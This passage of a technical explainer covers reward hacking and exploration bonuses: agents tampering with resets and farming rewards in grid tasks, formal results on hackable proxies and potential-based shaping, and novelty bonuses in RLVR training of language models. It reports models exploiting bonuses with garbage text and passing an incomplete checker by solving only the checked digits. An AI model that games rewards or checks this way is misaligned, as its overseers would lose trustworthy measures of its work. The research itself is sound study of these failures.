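| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 15% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 82% | 0.0% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | 90% | – |

Metoyer had predicted that, with a penalty of 0.1, agents would continue tampering and fail the task. Agents from seven of the 20 seeds still used the reset at least once per episode, but they all solved the task.

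With a penalty of 0.1, the first reset of an episode still brings a net gain of about 0.65, but the agent would earn most of that reward anyway by picking up the key and opening the door. In a simplified version of the task whose best policy can be computed exactly, the reset adds only 0.012 to the best return, so a penalty above about 0.0114 makes resetting not worthwhile. The trained agents needed a larger penalty for learning to recover reliably, though Metoyer tested no values between 0.01 and 0.1.

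A penalty works only if the designer knows about the exploit and can detect each use. In this experiment, the reset was a separate action, so it was easy to detect. An agent that could change its own reward through ordinary actions would be harder to penalize.

### Farming a limited reward

Agents sometimes farmed the same reward when no reset was available. After picking up the key, an agent could drop it, wait for the need to grow, and pick it up again. In DoorKey with rescaled advantages, agents did this in none of the 20 seeds when the need's growth rate was 1/640 or 1/160, but in 4 of 20 at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

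Even then, farming earned less reward than solving the task would have, so this too was a failure to learn. Metoyer examined farmers trained at 1/20 and found that they kept the need to pick things up fairly low but let the other two needs rise close to their maximum. Their total reward from the needs was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. He suspected that they had settled into farming before finding the goal, but starting some agents in the goal room early in training made no real difference. Ten of 20 still farmed, compared with nine of 20 without this help.

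Whether agents farmed the reward depended on both the learner's settings and the task. In DoorKey, agents did not farm the need-based reward in any seed when the learner did not rescale advantages. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but almost all stopped once they had learned the task.

For comparison, Metoyer tested an unlimited bonus, a fixed reward for every event, including repeats. Agents trained with all 20 seeds farmed it, even without rescaling. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned about 77 from the bonus, far more than the task reward of at most 1. This behavior is much closer to the boat race, because going straight to the goal would have earned less.

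The limit therefore prevented farming from being the best strategy, but it did not guarantee that the agent would learn a better one. The evidence covers two small grid tasks and one learning algorithm. As in the later study, Metoyer recorded his predictions in advance, and he reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. He calculated the returns of the best solutions only after the experiments.

### When a proxy is hackable

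In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition of a hackable proxy reward. Let J(π) be the expected return from the true reward under policy π, and P(π) the expected return from the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

P(π′) > P(π) but J(π′) < J(π)

Switching from π to π′ then improves performance on the proxy but worsens it on the real goal. The definition covers all pairs of policies under consideration, so a proxy can be hackable even if its best policy is also the best for the task.

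Suppose a boat scores 100 for finishing with a good number of targets and 120 for circling in the lagoon. If the designer adds 30 points for finishing, a good race scores 130 and circling is no longer the best strategy. But a boat that finishes without hitting any targets scores only 30. Switching from that policy to circling raises the score by 90 even though the boat no longer finishes, so the new reward is still hackable. A learner that starts with slow, clumsy races might never discover how to race well.

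Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are very hard to avoid. If the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if at least one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return. This is because each expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. In all other cases, some small change in these frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other.

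For example, suppose one policy finishes the task 90 per cent of the time and visits 10 new places, while another finishes 89.9 per cent of the time and visits 20. With a task reward of 1 and a bonus of 0.01 per new place, their totals are 1.000 and 1.099, so the second policy scores higher even though it does slightly worse on the task. A smaller bonus reduces how much task success the agent would give up for new places, but some trade-off remains as long as the bonus is positive and can change which policy ranks higher.

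Adding more reward terms does not generally make a proxy unhackable. A penalty for loops or a larger reward for badges can remove a particular exploit, but the proxy is unhackable only if the new total ranks every pair of policies correctly. Potential-based shaping can meet this requirement because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Other proxies can also be unhackable if the designer considers only a limited set of policies, but it is difficult to predict which policies a learner will try.

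Hackability doesn't measure how much task performance an agent would lose or how likely it is to find the exploit. A small coordinate bonus and the boat's targets can both be hackable, though the bonus may only add a few steps while the targets may make the agent lose the race. The theorem also doesn't mean that designers should avoid additional rewards. The *Pokémon Red* agent never reached the first milestone without its coordinate reward, even though removing that reward also removed the chance to exploit it.

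## Adding an exploration reward without changing the best policy

Even a small exploration reward can change which policy is best, because an agent may be able to collect it for much longer than the task takes. Suppose the discount γ is 0.99, each step gives a bonus of 0.02, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that reaches the goal after ten steps gets a discounted return of about 1.10, made up of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 from the task and about 0.19 from bonuses. An agent that never reaches the goal gets 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2.0, so the best policy is never to reach it. Finishing is better only when the bonus per step is below 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here.

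A bonus that shrinks with repeated visits can still make an agent waste time. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) show this in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* with a bonus of β/n in DoorKey, where n is the number of visits to the current position in the episode. Waiting one more step delays the task reward, which lowers its discounted value by at most 1 − γ, but adds a bonus of β/(n + 1). At β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the agent gains more than it loses by waiting on any tile it has visited up to three times.

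### The shaping rule and its proof

Lowering β reduces this problem but also weakens the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell instead restricted the form of the added reward. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and the agent receives its discounted change at every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 0.5 while the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the added reward is 0.495 for picking up the key, −0.005 for each step spent holding it, and −0.5 for dropping it. An agent that picks up the key and drops it on the next step gets a discounted total of 0.495 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle.

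The proof adds up these rewards over a whole episode. For three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum after T steps is γᵀ times the last potential, minus the first. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the γᵀ term shrinks to zero. If episodes end, the designer has to set Φ to zero in every final state, because otherwise the agent could gain by choosing where to finish. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the added reward cannot change how policies rank. A cyclist rewarded this way for being near the goal would gain nothing by circling. The middle terms of Metoyer's need-based reward also cancel, but its total depends on the agent's needs at the end, so it varies between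 policies.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews later work on the theorem. Among rewards that depend only on a transition, potential-based shaping is the only form guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment, although others can preserve it in particular ones. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a learner that keeps a table of action values, shaping has the same effect as starting each value at Φ(s) instead of zero. The choice of Φ therefore determines whether shaping improves or worsens the learner's first guess.

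### Why counts and prediction errors fall outside the theorem

The theorem requires Φ to give each state one fixed number. A count bonus shrinks each time the agent repeats a move between the same two states, and a prediction error depends on the predictor's past training, so no fixed Φ can produce either reward. With both rewards, the total bonus an agent collects depends on where it goes, which the shaping rule prevents.

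Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change during training. The reward must use the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. Bahrpeyma points out that a learner that trains on stored experience can easily break this rule. If it updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old value for the departure state, the intermediate terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma also warns that when Φ depends on the learner's own estimates, the proof covers a larger problem whose state includes those estimates, so the result does not automatically apply to the original task.

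In a 2025 result that Bahrpeyma also reviews, Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the agent's whole history. If this potential is bounded and never decreases during training, the agent that is best under the shaped reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best task return. The number of rooms discovered since training began would be such a potential, because it never decreases and cannot exceed the total number of rooms.

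### Subtracting the bonus later

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), from Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, converts an ordinary bonus into a safe one. Let Fₜ be the bonus at step t and Uₜ the discounted sum of bonuses from that step to the end of the episode. Then:

Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

This has the form of the shaping rule, with −Uₜ as the potential. The learner can give the agent Fₜ without knowing the future sum. The only difficulty is at the end of the episode, where the total depends on what the agent did. PBIM therefore replaces the last bonus with a deduction of all the earlier ones, each divided by γ once for every step since the agent received it.

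In a three-step episode with bonuses of 0.5 and 0.3 on the first two steps and γ = 0.99, the added reward on the last step is −(0.5/0.99² + 0.3/0.99), or about −0.813. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses total 0.797, which this deduction cancels exactly.

The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. At any step, future bonuses and their deductions then cancel, leaving only the deduction for bonuses already received. That deduction is already fixed, so it does not affect which action is best. Count bonuses, ICM and RND meet this condition, but empowerment generally does not because it measures what the agent could do next.

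The deduction can be very large. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 on the first step of a 640-step episode requires a deduction of about 12 on the last. An agent may also learn that whatever it sees late in an episode is bad, which discourages exploration until it unlearns this. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each step's bonus, so that the final deduction averages about zero.

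### Reward matching

Generalised reward matching (GRM), in Forbes and colleagues' longer paper, lets the learner make the deductions sooner. A matching function m(t, i) sets the share of the bonus from step i that the learner deducts at step t:

corrected bonusₜ = Fₜ − sum over i ≤ t of m(t, i) × Fᵢ/γᵗ⁻ⁱ

The best policies stay the same if the shares for each bonus add up to 1 by the end of the episode, the learner never deducts a bonus before the agent has received it, and the bonus meets PBIM's condition. Deducting everything at the end gives PBIM, while deducting each bonus immediately removes it. The learner can also deduct each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 at step 5 leads to a deduction of about 0.022 at step 15. With D = 1, the agent mostly earns reward for moving to states with a larger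 bonus, much as in NovelD, except that NovelD sets negative values to zero, so its rewards don't cancel.

Forbes and colleagues tested these corrections on the smaller DoorKey task, using the β/n bonus described above. Their code counted how often each combination of the agent's true position and whether it held the key occurred, so the bonus relied on instrumentation. The table shows how many million steps each agent took to converge, with its average episode length afterwards in brackets.

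| Bonus | β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | β = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 (35.9) | never | never |
| Uncorrected | 1.46 (37.3) | 2.88 (60.5) | 6.07 (62.0) |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 1.67 (36.4) | 1.67 (51.8) | 1.26 (51.2) |
| PBIM, average not subtracted | 2.29 (37.1) | never | never |
| GRM, D = 10, average subtracted | 1.85 (36.8) | 1.50 (37.1) | 1.19 (38.0) |
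| GRM, D = 10, average not subtracted | 1.01 (37.4) | 1.17 (37.6) | 1.18 (37.6) |

At the two larger weights, the agent with the uncorrected bonus took over 60 steps to finish, while a ten-step delay reduced this to about 38. At the smallest weight, where waiting on a tile is never worthwhile, the agent learned more slowly with PBIM than with the uncorrected bonus. PBIM also failed twice without the average subtracted, although its best policy was still the right one. The paper describes 16 parallel copies of the environment rather than repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

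The best delay depended on the task. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, a simple learner found the best route within about 500 episodes without a bonus. With RND, it took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. The researchers had set RND's predictor to learn very slowly so that the bonus would keep distracting the learner. Final policies trained with a one-step delay always took the best route. Those trained with a ten-step delay and no subtraction of the average took noticeably longer, although that version had done well in DoorKey.

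Corrections of this kind can also remove the benefit of a bonus. According to Bahrpeyma, agents with corrected bonuses did no better on *Montezuma's Revenge* than an agent without a bonus. ADOPS, a 2025 method from the same group, kept the benefit in that game. It lets the total bonus differ between policies and adjusts the bonus only where, by the learner's estimates, it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies.

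### Fading the bonus or separating the policies

A simpler option is to lower β to zero during training, as in Behboudian and colleagues' method PIES. Once the bonus is gone, only the task reward determines the best policy. Forbes and colleagues object that the agent then spends part of its training without the bonus to guide it. The designer also has to guess when exploration will be finished. If β reaches zero before the agent has found the task reward, the agent has to keep looking for it without a bonus.

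Another option is to train two policies. An exploring policy receives the bonus and gathers experience, and a task policy learns from that experience using only the task reward. The designer deploys the task policy, so it doesn't matter if the explorer keeps seeking novelty. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) cites Huang and Ontañón's Action Guidance, which does this in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. Researchers have also used a separate explorer with language models. This approach needs a learner that can use experience gathered by a different policy. That becomes harder as the two policies diverge, because the explorer's data then contain little information about what the task policy would encounter.

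### EIPO

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduces Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which uses two policies to set the weight of the bonus automatically. EIPO aims to satisfy a constraint that the agent's policy earn the highest possible task return and, among the policies that do, to choose the one with the highest total of task reward and bonus.

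Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so EIPO estimates it with a second policy trained on the task reward alone. The mixed policy maximises:

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

This is equivalent to setting β to 1/(1 + α), in addition to the bonus's initial scale. The learner raises α, which reduces the bonus's influence, when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, and lowers α when it earns more. The learner alternates between the two policies to gather experience, and each update assumes that they still behave similarly.

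Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game. They estimated how likely each method was to beat an agent trained with PPO on the task reward alone, across all the games.

| Method | Chance of beating the task reward alone |
|---|---|
| RND | 0.49 |
| RND with scaled task rewards | 0.54 |
| The same, with a fading bonus | 0.57 |
| The same, with separate policies but no constraint | 0.51 |
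| EIPO | 0.65 |

EIPO also had a probability between 0.57 and 0.65 of beating each of the other four methods. In most games α rose over time, as in a schedule that fades the bonus, but in some it fell, so no fixed schedule would suit both cases. In *Carnival*, a late fall in α came with a jump in the score.

On the games where RND beats the task reward alone, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than RND's with scaled task rewards, but the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. The version with separate policies and no constraint lost nearly all of RND's advantage on these games. That version penalised the exploring policy for differing from the task policy, so other ways of separating the two might still work. On simulated control tasks, EIPO matched or beat the better of RND and the task reward alone.

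EIPO's constraint would protect the task return if the learner could enforce it exactly. In practice, the learner compares the mixed policy with the best task policy it has trained so far, and both may be poor. The gains were also less consistent when ICM replaced RND under the same settings, so EIPO may itself need tuning for each bonus.

### Reward matching on five MiniGrid tasks

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested whether reward matching (GRM) keeps an agent's behaviour close to what it would have learned without a bonus. They compared seven PPO agents. One had no bonus, and three each had a different one: a lifetime count bonus, a bonus for unpredictable actions, or ICM. The other three had the same bonuses corrected by GRM. Each agent trained ten times on each of five MiniGrid tasks.

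On DoorKey-8x8, the agent without a bonus learned the task in eight of ten runs. Its final return averaged about 0.95 in the successful runs and about 0.78 across all ten. Agents learned fastest with the count-based bonus. With every bonus, agents took longer to reach the highest return when GRM was added, but GRM eventually improved the results of the bonus for unpredictable actions.

In the Empty room, most bonuses sped up learning slightly, and GRM gave similar or better returns than the same bonus without it. In FourRooms, every bonus except the one for unpredictable actions with GRM lowered the average return. In RedBlueDoors, eight of ten runs succeeded without a bonus. All ten succeeded with counts and with either version of ICM, but only seven did with GRM applied to counts. The bonus for unpredictable actions led to a poor policy on its own, but seven runs succeeded when GRM was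 added.

DoorKey-16x16 was the hardest task, and only agents with count bonuses learned it. They succeeded in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it. Both versions used the same β, so the comparison is fair, but a difference of two runs could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also measured how far each final policy differed from the one learned without a bonus. They ran both policies for 5,000 steps on each of ten maps and recorded the share of time spent at every position. Policy divergence is the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, which ranges from 0 for identical shares to 2 for no overlap. If one agent divides its time 60–40 between two positions and the other 40–60, the divergence is 0.4. They left out DoorKey-16x16, where most agents had not learned the task.

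| Bonus | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Counts with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Unpredictable actions | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Unpredictable actions with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to the baseline in five of the twelve comparisons and moved it further away in seven. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the baseline was often not the best policy. In the Empty room, the baseline sometimes took routes with unnecessary turns, while the corrected bonus for unpredictable actions produced the best route despite a divergence of 0.78. Two baseline runs with different seeds would also differ from each other, so it is hard to say how much of any divergence comes from the bonus.

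Some comparisons also changed β. For the count-based reward, β was 1 in both FourRooms and RedBlueDoors without GRM, but with GRM it was 0.05 in FourRooms and 0.1 in RedBlueDoors. In different places, the paper gives the length of training as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames. Its listed settings imply about 2 million, a twentieth of what Kayal and colleagues used. Many agents may therefore have stopped training well before reaching their best policy.

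### Why learning can still be slow or aim at the wrong goal

With GRM, the corrected bonuses in every episode add up to zero after discounting, so in the 20-choice task, an episode that fails at the nineteenth choice has the same return as one that fails at the first. A learner that judged each action only by everything that followed it would get no guidance from the bonus. The bonus helps because learners such as PPO also rely on estimates of future reward, which take time to reflect the deductions. Forbes and colleagues similarly describe late deductions as a way to hide from the agent that the bonus is worthless in the long run. An agent that learns about the deductions too soon stops exploring before it has found the task reward, while one that learns too late keeps the habits the correction was meant to remove.

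The theorems compare finished policies, so they do not show which one a learner will reach. The best policy may be one that agents almost never learn, as in Metoyer's reset tests. Adding a constant to the potential makes no difference in theory, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which it improved learning with neural networks.

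These methods also preserve the best policy under a flawed task reward. A potential based on progress around the course might have helped the boat in *CoastRunners* learn to race at first, but circling would have remained the best policy.

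## Exploration bonuses in the training of language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In much of its training for maths and programming, the reward arrives only after the last token. This resembles the 20-choice task, except that the model has already learned from vast amounts of text, so it starts out likely to make sensible choices. Researchers have adapted visit counts, random network distillation (RND) and other bonuses to this setting, with mixed results.

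### Verifiable rewards and pass@k

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model samples several answers to each problem. The checker compares the final answer to a maths problem with a known one, and runs unit tests on code to see whether it gives the right outputs. The task reward is designer-specified because the checker uses facts that the model does not observe.

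A common learner, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer receives a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) point out in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* that this kind of training can reinforce only what the model samples, so finding new solutions depends on exploration.

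Training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 60 per cent of its answers and by another in 10 per cent. Both methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces the first six times as often because the model samples it more. The gap between them widens, and the model may eventually stop using the second.

To detect narrowing, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Because p is unknown, they usually sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and calculate:

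pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only wrong ones. With 4 correct answers among 64, pass@8 is about 42 per cent.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time before training, and afterwards solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@64 falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent.

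In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries. On Spider, a benchmark with databases the model had not trained on, single-answer accuracy rose from 69.0 to 74.7 per cent, while pass@16 fell from 94.6 to 82.9. But pass@64 rose slightly, from 73.8 to 74.6, when Punjwani and Goldblum trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

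### What counts as a state in text

When a language model generates text, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the token. Zhang and colleagues note that these transitions are completely predictable when the model uses no outside tools. A bonus for errors in predicting the next state, like the one in ICM, would therefore have no errors to reward.

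Counting is difficult because long texts almost never repeat exactly. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried counting SimHash codes of whole answers instead, but most answers fell into the same or neighbouring codes, so very different solutions looked equally familiar.

Other methods use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its network computes as it processes the text. The table gives each bonus's definition of a state and its measure of novelty.

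| Bonus | State | What the bonus compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The whole answer | What the current model was likely to write |
| Value disagreement | The text up to each token | Texts used to train the value estimates |
| Coin-flip counts | The text up to each token, as a hidden state | Texts seen earlier in training |
| Elliptical bonus | The whole answer, as an average of its hidden states | Other answers in the same batch |
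| RND | The whole answer, as an average of hidden states from three layers | Earlier answers in the same run |

All five are intrinsic rewards, because the learner can compute them without the correct answer.

### Surprise and disagreement

Dai and colleagues measure surprise by the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, which is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. The bonus is about 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. They cap it relative to the checker's reward, r:

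total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

Here ω is a weight that falls during training, α scales the bonus and κ sets the cap. With ω = 1 and κ = 2, a correct answer with a reward of 1 can receive at most 1.5, and a wrong answer with a reward of −1 can receive at most −0.5, however surprising it is.

The bonus favours correct answers to which the model assigned a low probability, and leaves the largest penalty on wrong answers to which it assigned a high one. A bonus for the entropy of the model's choices doesn't do this, because it depends on the probabilities of all the possible next tokens and is the same whichever one the model picks.

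The second bonus in *CDE* uses PPO, which trains a value estimate that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Dai and colleagues train up to 16 of these estimates on random subsets of the data and reward the model for reaching texts where the estimates disagree. This resembles the ensemble of forward models, but the estimates predict the reward rather than the next observation. Disagreement fell during training and was greater on unfamiliar sets of questions, as expected if it works like a count-based bonus.

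### Counts and elliptical bonuses

The method in *Count Counts*, named MERCI, uses a coin-flip network, which estimates a visit count n from random labels. The network is a second copy of the language model with a small added layer that predicts 20 coin flips. It gives an estimate of 1/n after each token, and the bonus for the answer is:

bonus = √(sum of 1/n over the selected tokens / length of the answer)

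For an answer of 100 tokens with 30 selected, each with an estimated count of 4, the bonus is √(7.5/100), or about 0.27.

To select tokens, the learner first keeps a fixed share of them, those with the highest values of 1/n. It then discards isolated tokens, because a new line of reasoning should cover several tokens in a row. Finally, it removes tokens irrelevant to the task, such as meaningless repetition, rare characters, and program code in maths answers where the model cannot run it. This last step depends on the task, so a person still has to decide which kinds of novelty matter.

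The learner then compares bonuses within the group of answers and sets any below the average to zero. The remaining bonuses can increase a positive advantage or move a negative one toward zero by no more than a fixed fraction, so they cannot make a negative advantage positive.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the elliptical bonus, which is larger for embeddings that point in directions the learner has rarely seen. They include each answer in the set it is compared against, which keeps its bonus between 0 and 1. Suppose a group contains seven answers with identical embeddings and an eighth whose embedding is at right angles to theirs. With a very small regularization parameter λ, the seven get about 1/7 each and the eighth gets about 1. The learner restarts the comparison for each batch, so the bonus does not shrink when the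 model repeats the same varied answers later in training.

### Gains over the same training without a bonus

The table gives percentages of correct answers, averaged over several maths benchmarks or, for Spider, measured with one answer per question.

| Bonus | Model and learner | Test | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 4 maths benchmarks | 48.2 | 50.6 |
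| Value disagreement, 4 or 16 estimates | Qwen3-4B-Base, PPO | 4 maths benchmarks | 46.5 | about 48.5 |
| Coin-flip counts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 6 maths benchmarks | 40.5 | 42.2 |
| Coin-flip counts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 6 maths benchmarks | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Coin-flip counts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | Spider | 74.7 | 78.0 |
| Coin-flip counts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DAPO | Spider | 76.8 | 77.3 |

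Most of the gains are between 1.7 and 3.3 points. The effect on pass@k was larger on hard problems and less consistent elsewhere. Adding MERCI to GRPO raised pass@256 from 50 to 60 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, though this is a gain of only three problems out of 30. Pass@16 fell slightly on two of the other maths benchmarks, and pass@8 fell slightly on a third. On Spider, pass@16 rose from 82.9 to 85.6 per cent, still nine points below the model's score before any reinforcement learning.

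Tuyls and colleagues added the elliptical bonus to GRPO when training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on three maths benchmarks. With many samples per problem, the model trained with GRPO alone did worse than the original model, and the bonus prevented this. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 samples as the GRPO-only model did with 256. The original model also assigned lower probability to the bonus-trained model's answers than to those of the GRPO-only model, which suggests that training with the bonus did more than make the original model's usual answers more frequent.

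When Dai and colleagues kept the weight of the perplexity bonus constant, average accuracy was 48.2 per cent, the same as with no bonus. Accuracy reached 50.6 per cent when they kept the weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly.

The perplexity bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. In ordinary GRPO training, this difference was present at first but gradually disappeared.

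### Novel text without better answers

A language model can easily earn a perplexity bonus by producing unusual text. If every token in an answer had a probability of 0.1, the bonus before scaling would be 2.3, more than the reward of 1 for being correct, and a string of random characters could earn even more. Dai and colleagues warn that an unlimited bonus could therefore lead to poor answers with high perplexity. The model would be like an agent with a remote control for a noisy TV, since it can produce the randomness itself.

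Bonuses based on hidden states can have the same weakness. Without further training, Tuyls and colleagues used the elliptical bonus to pick a varied subset of a model's answers to check. For most models and tasks, this found a correct answer with fewer checks than picking at random. It did not help when they sampled answers at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel but were rarely correct. The method also gave no benefit, or did harm, with the weakest models, whose hidden states may be less informative.

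Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when they gave an RND bonus to every answer, because a model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage". They then gave the bonus only to correct answers:

reward = correctness (+1 or −1) + λ × novelty, if correct − length penalty

The length penalty is at most 1, so a correct answer scores at least 0 and a wrong one scores at most −1. The bonus therefore cannot make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

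Even so, adding this bonus directly to DAPO did not help. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks, pass@1 then pass@64. The last two rows show the fix that Punjwani and Goldblum propose.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with RND bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
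| DAPO for four times as long | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

With the bonus, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 9.4 different final answers per problem on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8.5 without it. However, pass@64 fell slightly, so the added variety did not help the model solve more problems. A model can increase some measures of diversity just by rephrasing the same solution.

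The bonus also reduced abilities that the training did not test. Scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, logic and instruction following fell below those of the original model. Punjwani and Goldblum call the drops modest but expect they could grow with longer training. A maths checker rewards only a small part of what a model can do, so a model could forget most of its general knowledge and still earn a high reward. Punjwani and Goldblum also left out the usual GRPO penalty for drifting from the original model, which might have limited the damage.

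These results don't rule out the gains reported for the other bonuses, because Dai et al. and Zhang et al. limited their bonuses more strictly and the studies used different models. But the reported gains are in maths and SQL, so it is unclear whether those models also lost general abilities.

### Training a separate explorer

Punjwani and Goldblum's repair, Exploration-Distillation, applies the idea of separate exploring and task policies to language models. It works in four steps:

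1. Train an explorer, a copy of the model, with the RND bonus.
2. Keep its answers that are correct, finish within the length limit and contain no repetitive loops. Choose the shortest for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. Train another copy, the student, to imitate these answers.
4. Train the student with DAPO and no novelty bonus.

The explorer can then lose general abilities without directly harming the student, because the student learns only from the filtered answers. In the full version, several explorers train in parallel, and the student becomes the starting point for the next round.

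One round of the method used the same number of reinforcement learning updates as ordinary DAPO and did better than DAPO trained for four times as long. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.8 per cent with the complete method, 50.1 with ordinary DAPO, and 49.8 when either the filter or the final reinforcement learning was removed. Replacing RND with an elliptical or nearest-neighbour bonus lowered the average over the five benchmarks by at most 1.6 points, which still left it above DAPO's.

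Comparing the whole method with DAPO does not show how much of the gain comes from the novelty bonus, because imitating short, correct solutions could help by itself. The student did best when the explorer's bonus had a moderate weight of about 0.5, which suggests that the bonus contributed. At a weight of 2, the explorer gave 23.6 different answers per problem, but the student gave only 7.9, fewer than the original model's 8.9.

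Another option is to train for pass@k directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) describes methods that credit an answer with how much it improves on the best of k − 1 others. A correct answer then earns credit only if all the others are wrong. At k = 8, the probability that the other seven are all wrong is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent, on a problem the model solves 5 per cent of the time, but less than 1 per cent on a problem it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems without a novelty bonus that developers must tune and the model might exploit. The model still gets no training signal from a problem until it samples a correct answer.

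### Passing the checker without doing the task

Capping a bonus or giving it only for correct answers works only as well as the checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes an experiment with a deliberately incomplete checker. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table and give the resulting 12-digit answer. Every digit is 1 or 2, and only the last two are checked, so an answer with the other ten wrong still earns the full reward. Random digits would pass one time in four but be completely right only once in 4,096. A model could pass every time by working out just the last pair.

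An explorer that found this shortcut would receive its novelty bonus as if the answer were correct, and the filter would pass the answer on to the student. Training for pass@k would reinforce the shortcut too.

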